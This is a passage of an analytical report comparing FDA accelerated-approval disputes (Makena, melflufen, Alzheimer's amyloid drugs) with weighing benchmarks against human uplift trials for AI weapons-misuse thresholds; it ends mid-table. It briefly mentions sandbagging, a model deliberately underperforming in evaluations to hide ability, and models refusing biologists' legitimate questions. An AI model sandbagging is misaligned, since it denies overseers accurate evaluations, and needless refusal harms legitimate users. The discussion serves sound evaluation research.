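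The evidence for Makena came from the Meis trial, which randomised 463 American women between 1999 and 2002. Of the women on Makena, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The researchers had not set out to test whether the babies were healthier. In a later count, 11.9% of the babies in the Makena group had died or had a serious complication, compared with 17.2% in the placebo group, but chance could explain the difference.

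In 2006 an FDA panel voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for the baby's health. According to the FDA's briefing, nobody fully understands what sets off early labour, and if the cause is something harmful in the womb, keeping the baby there could make matters worse. The agency changed its position after new research indicated that even babies born at 34 to 36 weeks do worse than full-term babies, and it granted the drug accelerated approval in February 2011.

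The placebo group's unusually high rate of preterm birth, 55%, was another warning sign. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 37% of untreated women would deliver early, which was the rate they saw in the women on Makena. One centre, the University of Alabama, had also enrolled 27% of the participants.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, ran from 2009 to 2018 and randomised 1,708 women in nine countries. It used nearly the same entry criteria as the Meis trial, and its main outcomes included the health of the babies. The results were very different:

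| Outcome | Meis: Makena | Meis: placebo | PROLONG: Makena | PROLONG: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 12% | 17% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

In October 2019 a panel voted 16 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that Makena prevented preterm birth. The consumer group Public Citizen had already petitioned the FDA to ban the drug. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in October 2020.

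### The argument that PROLONG enrolled the wrong women

Covis Pharma, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed the benefit but argued that the trial could not have done so. In its written submission, Covis Pharma (2022) pointed out that 59% of the women in the Meis trial were Black, compared with 6.7% in PROLONG. About 61% of PROLONG's participants lived in Russia or Ukraine and 23% in the United States. The two groups also differed in education, marital status and substance use during pregnancy, all of which are associated with preterm birth.

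The placebo groups reflected this difference in risk: 55% of the women gave birth early in the Meis trial and 22% in PROLONG. A drug that prevents a fixed share of preterm births has fewer to prevent in a low-risk group, so a trial needs more women to detect the effect. Covis therefore argued that PROLONG was too small. It also questioned whether all the participants belonged in the trial, because doctors in Russia and Ukraine probably estimated the length of earlier pregnancies from the woman's last period. That method is less reliable than ultrasound, so some of the earlier births recorded as preterm may not have been.

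Accelerated approval had helped to produce this mismatch. Once Makena was on sale, few American women at high risk would accept even a one-in-three chance of a placebo. Enrolling women in the United States grew steadily harder after 2011, and the researchers relied more on other countries. American doctors' guidelines already recommended the drug, so the American women who did enrol may have been at lower risk than those who chose to take it.

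Covis asked the FDA to restrict Makena to women whose earlier preterm birth had come before 34 weeks and to leave it on sale during a new trial, which it estimated would take three to six years. Of 12 researchers it surveyed at centres from the Meis trial, 11 were interested in taking part, and the other thought the Meis trial had already settled the question. Three years earlier, however, Makena's previous owner had called another American trial unethical and infeasible, according to Citeline's *Makena Randomized, Controlled Trial Proposal Shows Evolution In Covis' Thinking*.

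The argument had support outside the company. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists agreed that PROLONG was underpowered. Three academics made a similar case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, though one, Mark Klebanoff, had been an investigator in the Meis trial. At the hearing, patient advocates argued that the drug's failure to help a group of mostly white Europeans was not a reason to withdraw it from Black American women.

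### The answer to that argument

The FDA's drug centre agreed that women in the two Makena trials had different risks of preterm birth. But it said a factor that raises this risk doesn't necessarily change how well the drug works. Only a factor that changes how well the drug works could explain why Makena worked in one trial and failed in the other.

The drug centre found no support for the idea that Makena works only in high-risk women. If that were true, higher-risk women should have benefited more than others in the Meis trial and at least a little in PROLONG. But the apparent benefit in the Meis trial was similar in Black and non-Black women, and in women whose earlier baby had come before or after 34 weeks. In PROLONG, the drug centre found no benefit in Black women, in American women, or in women with several risk factors at once. PROLONG's American group was also not small by comparison,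 with 391 women, 113 of them Black. Their preterm birth rate on placebo was 28%, which is within the normal range for American women with a previous preterm birth, so by that standard the Meis trial was the outlier.

In response to the claim that PROLONG was too small, the centre calculated that the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in births before 37 weeks, roughly the effect in the Meis trial, even at the lower placebo rate. It cautioned that power calculations made after a trial can mislead, and gave more weight to the confidence intervals. The relative risk of birth before 37 weeks was 0.68 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.84) in the Meis trial and 1.06 (0.88 to 1.28) in PROLONG. The intervals do not overlap, and PROLONG's excludes any reduction greater than 12%.

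PROLONG was less informative about the babies. The relative risk of death or a serious complication was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.61. This excludes the 35% reduction that the researchers had hoped to find, but not a 25% reduction. The case against a benefit to babies therefore depends partly on Makena's failure to prolong pregnancy, which was how it was supposed to help them.

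The comparisons between groups of women also had limits. A trial of 463 women can miss a real difference between Black and non-Black women, and the centre described large uncertainty in its own analysis. The centre had shown that nothing in the data supported Covis's explanation, but it could not rule that explanation out.

Covis's own evidence for a high-risk group was weaker. It relied on an analysis of 87 of PROLONG's 1,708 women, using a new, unplanned measure, and the company described the result as "hypothesis generating". An earlier version of the high-risk group had included trial sites partly based on how many women on placebo gave birth early there, which favours the drug because it picks out sites where the placebo group happened to do badly.

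The centre also considered evidence from outside the two trials. Randomised trials in women carrying twins, women carrying triplets and women with HIV had found no effect on preterm birth, and five observational studies had found none either. Covis replied that the randomised trials had tested other groups of women and that observational studies are unreliable. Both points are true, but apart from the Meis trial there was little evidence that the drug worked.

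### The vote and the ruling on Makena

Celia Witten, a senior FDA official from outside the drug centre, chaired the three-day hearing on Makena in October 2022 and summarized it in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023). The panel, which included ten practising obstetricians, voted 15 to 0 that the PROLONG trial had not verified a benefit to babies. It voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented preterm birth, and 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during a new trial.

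Several members who voted against Makena did not think anyone had proved it ineffective. One of them, Dr Ellenberg, said the evidence was "back to square zero". She also said that low power would have been a reasonable objection if PROLONG had leaned towards a benefit, but it had not. The member who abstained did so because nobody had shown that the drug was ineffective. So the panel largely agreed about the evidence, and the result depended on who had the burden of proof.

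Pink Sheet's *Makena Panel Vote Adversely Influenced By Framing Of Withdrawal Question, Covis Says* reports the company's complaint that Witten had narrowed the last question, preventing the panel from voting on Covis's proposal to restrict the drug to high-risk women. Witten considered the proposal in her report but rejected it because she saw no good evidence that the drug benefited any group, including the 87 women.

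Covis had also argued that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale. Most of the panel thought the opposite. The patient representative said that if the drug were available, she would find a way to get it instead of risking a placebo. Witten agreed that keeping the drug on sale would make a trial harder, but said the decision should depend on whether its benefits outweighed its risks rather than on how easy a trial would be. Without a demonstrated benefit, she said, they could not. She gave a similar answer to the argument about fairness to Black women, adding that an ineffective drug on the market might discourage companies from developing a better one.

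Covis then offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if women could finish their 21-week courses. The FDA refused, as Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey* reports. On 6 April 2023 Commissioner Robert Califf and the chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, withdrew the approval with immediate effect, along with those of eight generic versions. Califf's reason, in the FDA announcement, was that a drug needs a favourable balance of benefit and risk to keep its approval. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time that the agency had formally forced a drug approved on early data off the market. (Avastin had lost only one of its uses.)

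### Melflufen: slower cancer growth, but possibly shorter lives

In February 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to melflufen for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. It did so because the drug shrank tumours in about a quarter of patients in a small trial, which had no comparison group and enrolled people who had run out of other options. The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, randomised 495 patients to melflufen or an established drug, pomalidomide.

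Patients on melflufen went a median of 6.8 months before their cancer progressed, against 4.9 months on pomalidomide, a statistically significant improvement on the marker. But they lived a median of 19.8 months, against 25.0 months on pomalidomide. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.44), so the trial did not show that melflufen shortened lives, but it did not rule out a substantial increase in deaths either.

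The FDA warned doctors about the deaths in July 2021, and the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, stopped selling melflufen in the United States that October. The company later reversed its decision to give up the approval, arguing that the harm was concentrated in patients who had previously had a stem-cell transplant and that other patients might live longer on the drug. In September 2022 a panel voted 14 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The FDA withdrew the approval in February 2024, about seven months after giving formal notice. This was the first withdrawal under the 2022 rules. The European Medicines Agency, however, had accepted the argument about transplants and approved melflufen for a narrower group of patients.

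### The amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain, and many researchers believe that amyloid helps cause the disease. The drug aducanumab removes amyloid. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial found no benefit.

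Aducanumab's clinical trials disagreed before the FDA had approved the drug. In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of an FDA advisory panel voted against accepting the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval because aducanumab reduced amyloid, a basis for approval it had not asked the panel to consider. Three panel members resigned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that the FDA's own statisticians had found no association between the change in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the trials.

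The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab, but a coverage decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely determined what happened to the drug. It had a list price of $56,000 a year, and Medicare agreed to pay for it only for patients in approved randomised trials. Few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial, so aducanumab left the market without a ruling on whether it worked.

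Lecanemab also removes amyloid, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023. By then its manufacturer, Eisai, had finished a confirmatory trial of 1,795 patients. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. An FDA advisory panel voted 6 to 0 that the trial had verified a benefit, and the FDA granted full approval in July 2023.

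Critics doubt that patients or their families would notice lecanemab's benefit of 0.45 points, and 12.6% of patients on the drug had brain swelling, against 1.7% on placebo. Lecanemab's success does not show that the FDA was right about aducanumab. Several earlier drugs had targeted amyloid without slowing the disease, and how much amyloid a drug removes, how fast, and which type may all matter.

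### How often later trials confirm a benefit

The best recent count for cancer drugs is by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024). They looked at 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so that each had more than five years for a confirmatory trial to report. Twenty (43%) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of about six years.

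The gap between 20 and 29 arises because the FDA often accepts another marker as confirmation. For example, a drug may get accelerated approval for shrinking tumours and full approval for delaying their growth. Defenders point out that survival is hard to measure in cancer. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides its effect on survival. So 43% is the share of drugs with a demonstrated benefit, and some of the others may also help patients. But the markers are often weak predictors of survival. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 FDA studies of cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival.

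### The case for and against the pathway

HIV drugs are the best case for accelerated approval. The FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir in March 1996 based on markers such as viral load. Less than a year later, researchers stopped a trial of 1,156 patients early because only 6% of those taking indinavir with two older drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those taking the older drugs alone. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. More people would have died if the FDA had waited for the trial. Viral load measures the virus that causes the disease, and a trial that could test the approval was already running when the FDA granted it.

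Early approval also encourages companies to develop drugs that would otherwise take too long to test. The Institute for Progress, which favours wider use of good surrogates, cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The study estimated that shortening the time to market by one year raised private investment by 7 to 23%.

The case against accelerated approval is that confirmation often comes late and sometimes never. Once a drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales, and patients have little reason to join one. In 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against the advice of a panel and its own scientists. The Federation of American Scientists reports that three more drugs were approved based on the same marker, a small increase in a muscle protein, and that when it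 wrote its memo no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them. According to the Institute for Progress, several analyses have found that cancer drugs typically stay on the market, and insurers continue to pay for them, even after trials fail to show longer survival.

The 2022 rules address the delay by letting the FDA require a trial to have started before approval. They do less about the quality of the markers, because the FDA still decides case by case which ones are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

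### Who had to prove what, and how long it took

In the Avastin, Makena and melflufen cases, the burden of proof was on the company, so a null trial could end an approval. This happened to Makena even though several panel members thought that it might still help someone. Aducanumab is the exception, since the FDA approved it despite a negative trial and gave the company nine years to resolve the doubt.

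All three companies argued that the confirmatory trial had missed the patients or the combination for which the drug worked. Each time, the FDA answered that an explanation found after a failed trial justifies another trial, but not keeping the drug approved in the meantime. European regulators were more willing to accept such explanations for Avastin and melflufen, so the FDA's answer was a choice about how to handle uncertainty, and other regulators could reasonably choose differently. Anyone making a provisional ruling on an AI model faces the same choice.

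The three cases also differ in how the marker failed. Makena's effect on the marker disappeared in a second trial, which suggests that the original result was partly or wholly due to chance. Avastin's effect on its marker shrank. Only melflufen improved the marker again in the confirmatory trial while survival worsened. An adjudicator with conflicting evidence can therefore ask whether anyone has reproduced the encouraging result before asking whether it predicts the outcome.

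| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | What ended it | Time without confirmed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | FDA withdrew the use, November 2011 | 3 years 9 months |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | FDA withdrew the drug, April 2023 | 12 years 2 months |
| Melflufen, myeloma | February 2021 | FDA withdrew the drug, February 2024 | 3 years (US sales stopped after 8 months) |
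| Aducanumab, Alzheimer's | June 2021 | Company gave up the drug, January 2024 | 2 years 7 months |
| Lecanemab, Alzheimer's | January 2023 | FDA granted full approval, July 2023 | 6 months |

Patients took the drugs throughout these periods. Covis estimated that more than 350,000 women had used Makena, and cited as evidence of safety that it had received only 37 reports of blood clots. But by Covis's own figure for pregnant women in general, about 430 of these women would have had a clot without the drug. The reports must have missed most cases, so they are little help in judging whether Makena caused any. Witten also heard evidence of a possible cancer risk in children exposed before birth, which the drug centre considered unresolved.

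Makena's confirmatory trial, PROLONG, took up most of the drug's 12 years on the market. It started before the approval but did not finish until 2018. After the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal, the legal process took another two and a half years, including ten months to grant Covis's request for a hearing and 14 more to hold it. Some doctors did not wait for the ruling, and Covis told the hearing that use of Makena had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published.

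## Putting an AI dispute into the terms of a drug trial

The FDA's panels voted on narrow questions, such as whether the PROLONG trial had verified a benefit to babies. AI thresholds are usually vaguer. If the threshold is whether a model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", one side can cite a benchmark score and the other a null trial, and both can describe their evidence accurately. An adjudicator should therefore start by rewriting the threshold as a claim that evidence can settle.

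### Writing the threshold as a testable claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine and other fields, includes a template for such claims. A claim has to specify the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the effect size with its confidence interval.

For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the claim would be roughly that, over eight weeks, 5.2% of novices with the leading models of mid-2025 completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet (risk ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The claim does not cover trained biologists, later models or an actual weapon.

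*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model on 527 people. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, wrote its criteria before collecting data. The table compares its choices with those of the laboratory trial.

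| Part of the claim | Gupta and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | One unreleased model, retested after the company added safeguards | Leading models from three companies, without the filters that block dangerous answers |
| Users | At least one college course in a relevant science but no degree in it (no minimum for nuclear) | No more than two weeks' hands-on laboratory experience |
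| Task | Write a plan for a mass-casualty attack, or for smuggling nuclear material | Carry out harmless laboratory work similar to making a virus |
| Comparison | An ordinary search engine | The internet without AI |
| Effect that counts | A statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the rating scale | A statistically significant rise in the share who finish |

Changing any row can change the ruling. Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. The company then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer met the criteria. A test without safeguards shows what could happen if someone bypassed them, while a test with safeguards is closer to the product customers will use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these evaluations, notes that measuring a model's full ability may require giving participants a version without safeguards.

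How large an effect should count is also a choice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measures uplift as people's performance with the model divided by performance without it, and gives a fivefold gain as an example of a level that should cause concern. In the computer-based study described earlier, accuracy rose from 5% to 17%. That gain of about 3.4-fold would cross a twofold threshold but not a fivefold one.

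Ratios are also unstable when hardly anyone in the comparison group succeeds. If none of 20 people succeed without the model and one of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and the same paper treats an infinite ratio as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny. One success in 20 could easily be luck, so an adjudicator should also ask for the raw counts.

Criteria can be precise and still contain debatable judgements. Gupta and colleagues also asked whether experts rated the plans at least as likely to succeed as real plots had been. They set the threshold for radiological plans at 7%, because only 3 of 42 known radiological plots had reached the point of using a weapon. The thresholds were 26% for biological plans and 55% for chemical ones. The radiological plans averaged 23%, which was above their own threshold but below the other two.

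### Matching the roles

Once the claim is clear, each piece of evidence has a counterpart in a drug trial.

| In a drug trial | In an AI dispute |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Access to a particular model |
| Placebo | The internet without the model |
| Surrogate endpoint | Benchmark score |
| Outcome that the trial measures | Success on a safe task by people with the model |
| Outcome that matters | Actual misuse, which nobody can ethically test |

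Of the drug-trial terms, "surrogate" fits AI least exactly. A blood pressure reading comes from a patient who has taken the drug, but a benchmark score comes from the model with no user present. Schultzberg points out that researchers therefore can't check whether the score and the outcome move together in the same person. They can only compare many changes to an AI system, treating each as a trial, to see whether the changes that raise the score also improve the outcome.

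In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of cases for chemical weapons and 68% for radiological ones. Although these benchmark-like scores were almost identical, the study confirmed uplift over a search engine only for the radiological plans. Four types of weapon are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that expert-level answers do not guarantee uplift.

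### Where the comparison breaks down

In the arrhythmia trial, the investigators counted deaths, the outcome that mattered. An uplift trial can't measure actual misuse, so it uses a stand-in. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and tested the tasks separately, so their participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, participants wrote plans that nobody carried out, and experts estimated their chance of success.

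Opinions of this kind can mislead. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers preferred the notes they had written with AI, even though the AI did not help them choose the right patients to test. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Anyone who weighs a benchmark against an uplift trial is therefore comparing a distant marker with a closer one, much as the FDA does when it accepts a second marker to confirm a cancer drug's benefit.

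*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to check the closer marker. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as the expertise and time they require, then test whether uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on similar ones. The main text suggests that uplift on the first task should explain more than 25% of the variation in uplift on the others, but the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Even a strong result would not show that uplift on a harmless task predicts uplift on the harmful one.

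A drug also stays the same during a trial, as encainide did from 1987 to 1989, but the AI models that participants use can change. Hong and colleagues' trial ran from late June to 22 August 2025, and the participants with AI gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Models can also change less visibly. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

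Patients on a placebo usually can't get the drug, and in a blinded trial they don't know which pill they are taking. In an uplift trial, people in the comparison group may be able to open a chatbot, and everyone knows which group they are in. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported using AI, so cheating probably did not distort the result much.

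Expectations are harder to control. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These beliefs may affect how hard people work, though both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark. A drug company may choose a compound because it moves a marker, but drug trials have no equivalent of training a model on the test answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists test questions leaking into training data and developers optimising for popular tests among the reasons that scores rise faster than usefulness.

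For tests of dangerous ability, however, a developer has less reason to want a high score, because it may bring costly safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns of the opposite distortion, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in an evaluation and hides a stronger ability. A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate the danger, so an adjudicator should ask how the developer trained the model and how hard the testers tried to draw out its full ability.

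A drug trial estimates the effect on an average patient, which suits a doctor who will treat many people. In a misuse case, though, one very capable and determined user may be enough to cause harm. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. People who used the models more did not do better in the cell culture task, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result. Still, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

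### Why distrusting the marker has opposite effects

The most important difference is that the marker in the arrhythmia trial hid a danger, whereas a benchmark that overstates a dangerous ability raises a false alarm. Doctors who had trusted the marker had given patients a drug that killed some of them. Anyone who trusts the benchmark will treat a fairly harmless model as dangerous, so the developer may pay for unnecessary safeguards and the model may refuse biologists' legitimate questions.

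| | Trusting a marker that is wrong | Distrusting a marker that is right |
|---|---|---|
| Drug that improves the marker | Patients take a useless or harmful drug | Patients wait longer for a drug that works |
| AI model with a high score for dangerous ability | The developer adds safeguards that nobody needs | A dangerous model reaches the public without enough safeguards |

Distrusting the marker makes drug regulation stricter but AI regulation looser. So does the rule that a null trial outweighs a promising marker. The FDA applied this rule to Makena and took the drug off the market, whereas an adjudicator who applied it to an AI model would let the model be released with fewer restrictions.

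Someone who wants to be as cautious as the FDA should copy its burden of proof instead. Just as Covis had to show that Makena worked, the developer would have to show that the model does not give people substantial help, and a null trial alone may not be enough. How demanding the adjudicator should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

The closest AI counterpart to the arrhythmia drugs is a model that has reassuringly low benchmark scores but still helps people do harm. In that case, distrusting the scores does make regulation stricter.

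### How much weight trials should carry, and how strict they should be

Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to put real-world measurement first. They collected 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. For example, a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite good results in its developer's tests. The collection shows that such failures occur in several fields, but not how often, because it leaves out benchmarks that predicted well. Mondal and Bhardwaj focus on useful abilities, where an inflated score leads people to rely on a tool that doesn't work. For dangerous abilities, the same evidence suggests that some alarms are exaggerated.

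*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also calls for more trials with people, but mainly out of concern that current tests miss dangers. It recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, all on the same tasks. The model-only condition would be especially useful to an adjudicator because it provides something like a benchmark score to compare with the human results. This condition works for written tasks, but a model cannot do laboratory work without robots or other equipment.

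Raman and colleagues take a middle position. They would start with benchmarks, then test each assumption that connects a score to real use, reserving trials for the assumptions that depend on what people do.

People who want trials to meet clinical standards disagree about which mistake to guard against. A conventional trial is designed with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and, at 80% power, a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the planned size, so its miss rate is four times its false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that a miss is the worse mistake when the danger is catastrophic, and recommends 95% power. That is a large change, but it only makes the two error rates equal and does not put avoiding misses first.

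*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, replaces the usual 5% significance level with 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At the same power, this requires about 70% more participants. In the earlier example of AI raising a success rate from 10% to 15%, each group would need nearly 1,200 people instead of nearly 700.

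The stricter level makes sense for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, but for a dangerous ability it raises the chance of missing real uplift. Among participants who attended nearly all of Hong and colleagues' sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it (P = 0.025). This result meets the usual standard but not the stricter one. It was also one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. The guidelines ask researchers to report exact P values and grade the strength of the evidence, so an adjudicator would still see the result.

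Gupta and colleagues also guarded against false alarms by using a stricter significance level to allow for the number of comparisons they made. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends reporting results both with and without such corrections, because a strict correction can hide a real risk.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with ten people, rejects the clinical trial as a model for uplift studies. It argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for these studies, partly because regulators do not currently use them for yes-or-no decisions, and that they should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. An adjudicator ruling on a threshold has to make a yes-or-no decision, so description is not enough. Description can still help explain a result, for example by showing whether participants failed because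 the model gave bad advice or because they did not know what to ask.

### Novices or experts

Critics say that Hong et al. and Gupta et al. studied the wrong people, because participants in both studies had little training. Gupta et al. excluded experts for two reasons. The stronger reason is that, under most company frameworks, the test is whether a model enables people to pose a serious threat when they otherwise could not. OpenAI's framework refers to "novice actors", and Amazon's refers to people who are not experts in the subject. The weaker reason is the concern that experts' existing skill would inflate the measured effect. In a randomised trial, that skill would raise the results of both groups, so it would not by itself create a difference.

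A model that helped novices even slightly could create more potential attackers than one that helped experts a lot, because there are far more novices. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, there would be about 300 such people in a country of 300 million, but on average only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to have such intentions, and it leaves out their much better chance of success.

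Two past cases give some support to the other side. People with graduate training in science worked on weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Trained people can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. If so, a threshold that depends on novice trials would be crossed too late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. Specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Well-funded groups might improve less in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more because they already have skilled staff and equipment.

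There is little direct evidence on experts. Gupta and colleagues list two studies from 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift. Both studies were small and tested models that are now old.

Deciding which users matter may resolve part of the virology dispute. Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, and virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own fields, while the leading model scored 43.8%. The score may therefore be a fair sign that a model can help trained biologists, while the laboratory trial is evidence about novices, so both can be right. Covis similarly argued that PROLONG had enrolled the wrong women. The FDA could check this by looking at the higher-risk women in that trial, but Hong and colleagues admitted no trained biologists,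 so their trial can't be checked the same way. If the threshold is defined for novices, the adjudicator has to rule on novices, and can treat signs of expert uplift as a reason to revise the threshold. If it doesn't specify users, the adjudicator should settle which users count before weighing the evidence.

Trials of experts are difficult because experts differ so much in skill. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without it, with half using the model first. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this with 178 of their participants, who wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. But none of them used the model first, and nobody revised a plan without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra four hours of work.

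## Testing whether a benchmark predicts what people can do

Medical statisticians have two main ways of testing whether a marker can replace an outcome. They can check within a single trial whether the marker accounts for the treatment's whole effect on patients, or they can compare many trials to see whether treatments that move the marker further also help patients more. Only the second method suits a benchmark, and it needs many experiments that pair a change in score with a change in what people can do. Very few such experiments exist for dangerous abilities.

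### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice published the test for a single trial in 1989. Let T stand for the treatment a patient received, S for the marker (the surrogate) and Y for the outcome. The marker passes if

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's marker reading, knowing which treatment they had must not improve our prediction of their outcome. The treatment must also change the marker, and the marker must be related to the outcome.

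Suppose two heart attack survivors each have five extra heartbeats an hour, one taking flecainide and the other a placebo. If extra beats met Prentice's criterion, both would have the same risk of dying. In CAST, flecainide suppressed the beats but raised the death rate, so extra beats don't meet the criterion.

Researchers can check the criterion by fitting an equation to the trial's data:

Y = a + b × S + c × T

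Here b measures how strongly the marker is associated with the outcome, and c measures how much the treatment changes the outcome among people with the same marker reading. If the marker captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, c is zero, but no trial can show that c is exactly zero. Small trials often miss differences that exist, so a bad marker passes more easily in a smaller trial.

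A pass also applies only to the drug in that trial, since another drug may affect patients through a different mechanism. Researchers can't run the test on a benchmark, since no user takes part in producing the score.

### The surrogate paradox

A drug can improve a marker that is good for patients and still harm them. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It happens when the drug does harm by a route that bypasses the marker, as in CAST. It can also happen when the drug acts only through the marker, because an average can hide which patients improved. Imagine 100 patients who fall into two groups:

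| Patients | Marker without the drug | Marker with the drug | Does the marker matter to them? | Result of taking the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Bad | Good | No, they survive either way | They survive |
| 20 | Good | Bad | Yes, they survive only if it is good | They die |

The drug raises the number of patients with a good marker from 20 to 80 out of 100. A good marker never harms anyone, and it keeps 20 people alive. Yet all 100 patients survive without the drug, and 20 die with it. Prentice's test would reveal the problem, because patients with a bad marker all survive on a placebo and all die on the drug. But researchers can run that test only after counting the deaths, and they used a marker to avoid that wait.

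An average benchmark score can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 80 of a test's 100 questions cover facts that a novice could look up, and 20 cover the mistakes that stop novices in the laboratory. An update that improves a model on the 80 and worsens it on the 20 can raise the score while making the model less useful to a novice, and an update with the opposite effects can lower the score while making the model more dangerous. An adjudicator should therefore ask for scores by topic as well as the average.

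### Comparing effects across trials

To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers take two numbers from each trial, the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome. They then calculate

R² = (correlation between the marker effects and the outcome effects)²

R² ranges from 0 to 1. An R² of 0.6 means that differences in the marker effects account for 60% of the variation in the outcome effects. If R² is 0, the size of a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't help predict its effect on patients.

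The same data give the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the marker that predicts a real benefit with a chosen degree of confidence. If the relationship is weak, this threshold may be higher than any treatment can reach.

Schultzberg proves that a marker can pass either test while failing the other. Four imaginary trials show how it can pass Prentice's test and have an R² of 0:

| Trial | Effect on the marker | Outcome change per marker point | Effect on the outcome |
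|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +0.4 | +4 |
| B | +10 | −0.4 | −4 |
| C | +20 | +0.2 | +4 |
| D | +20 | −0.2 | −4 |

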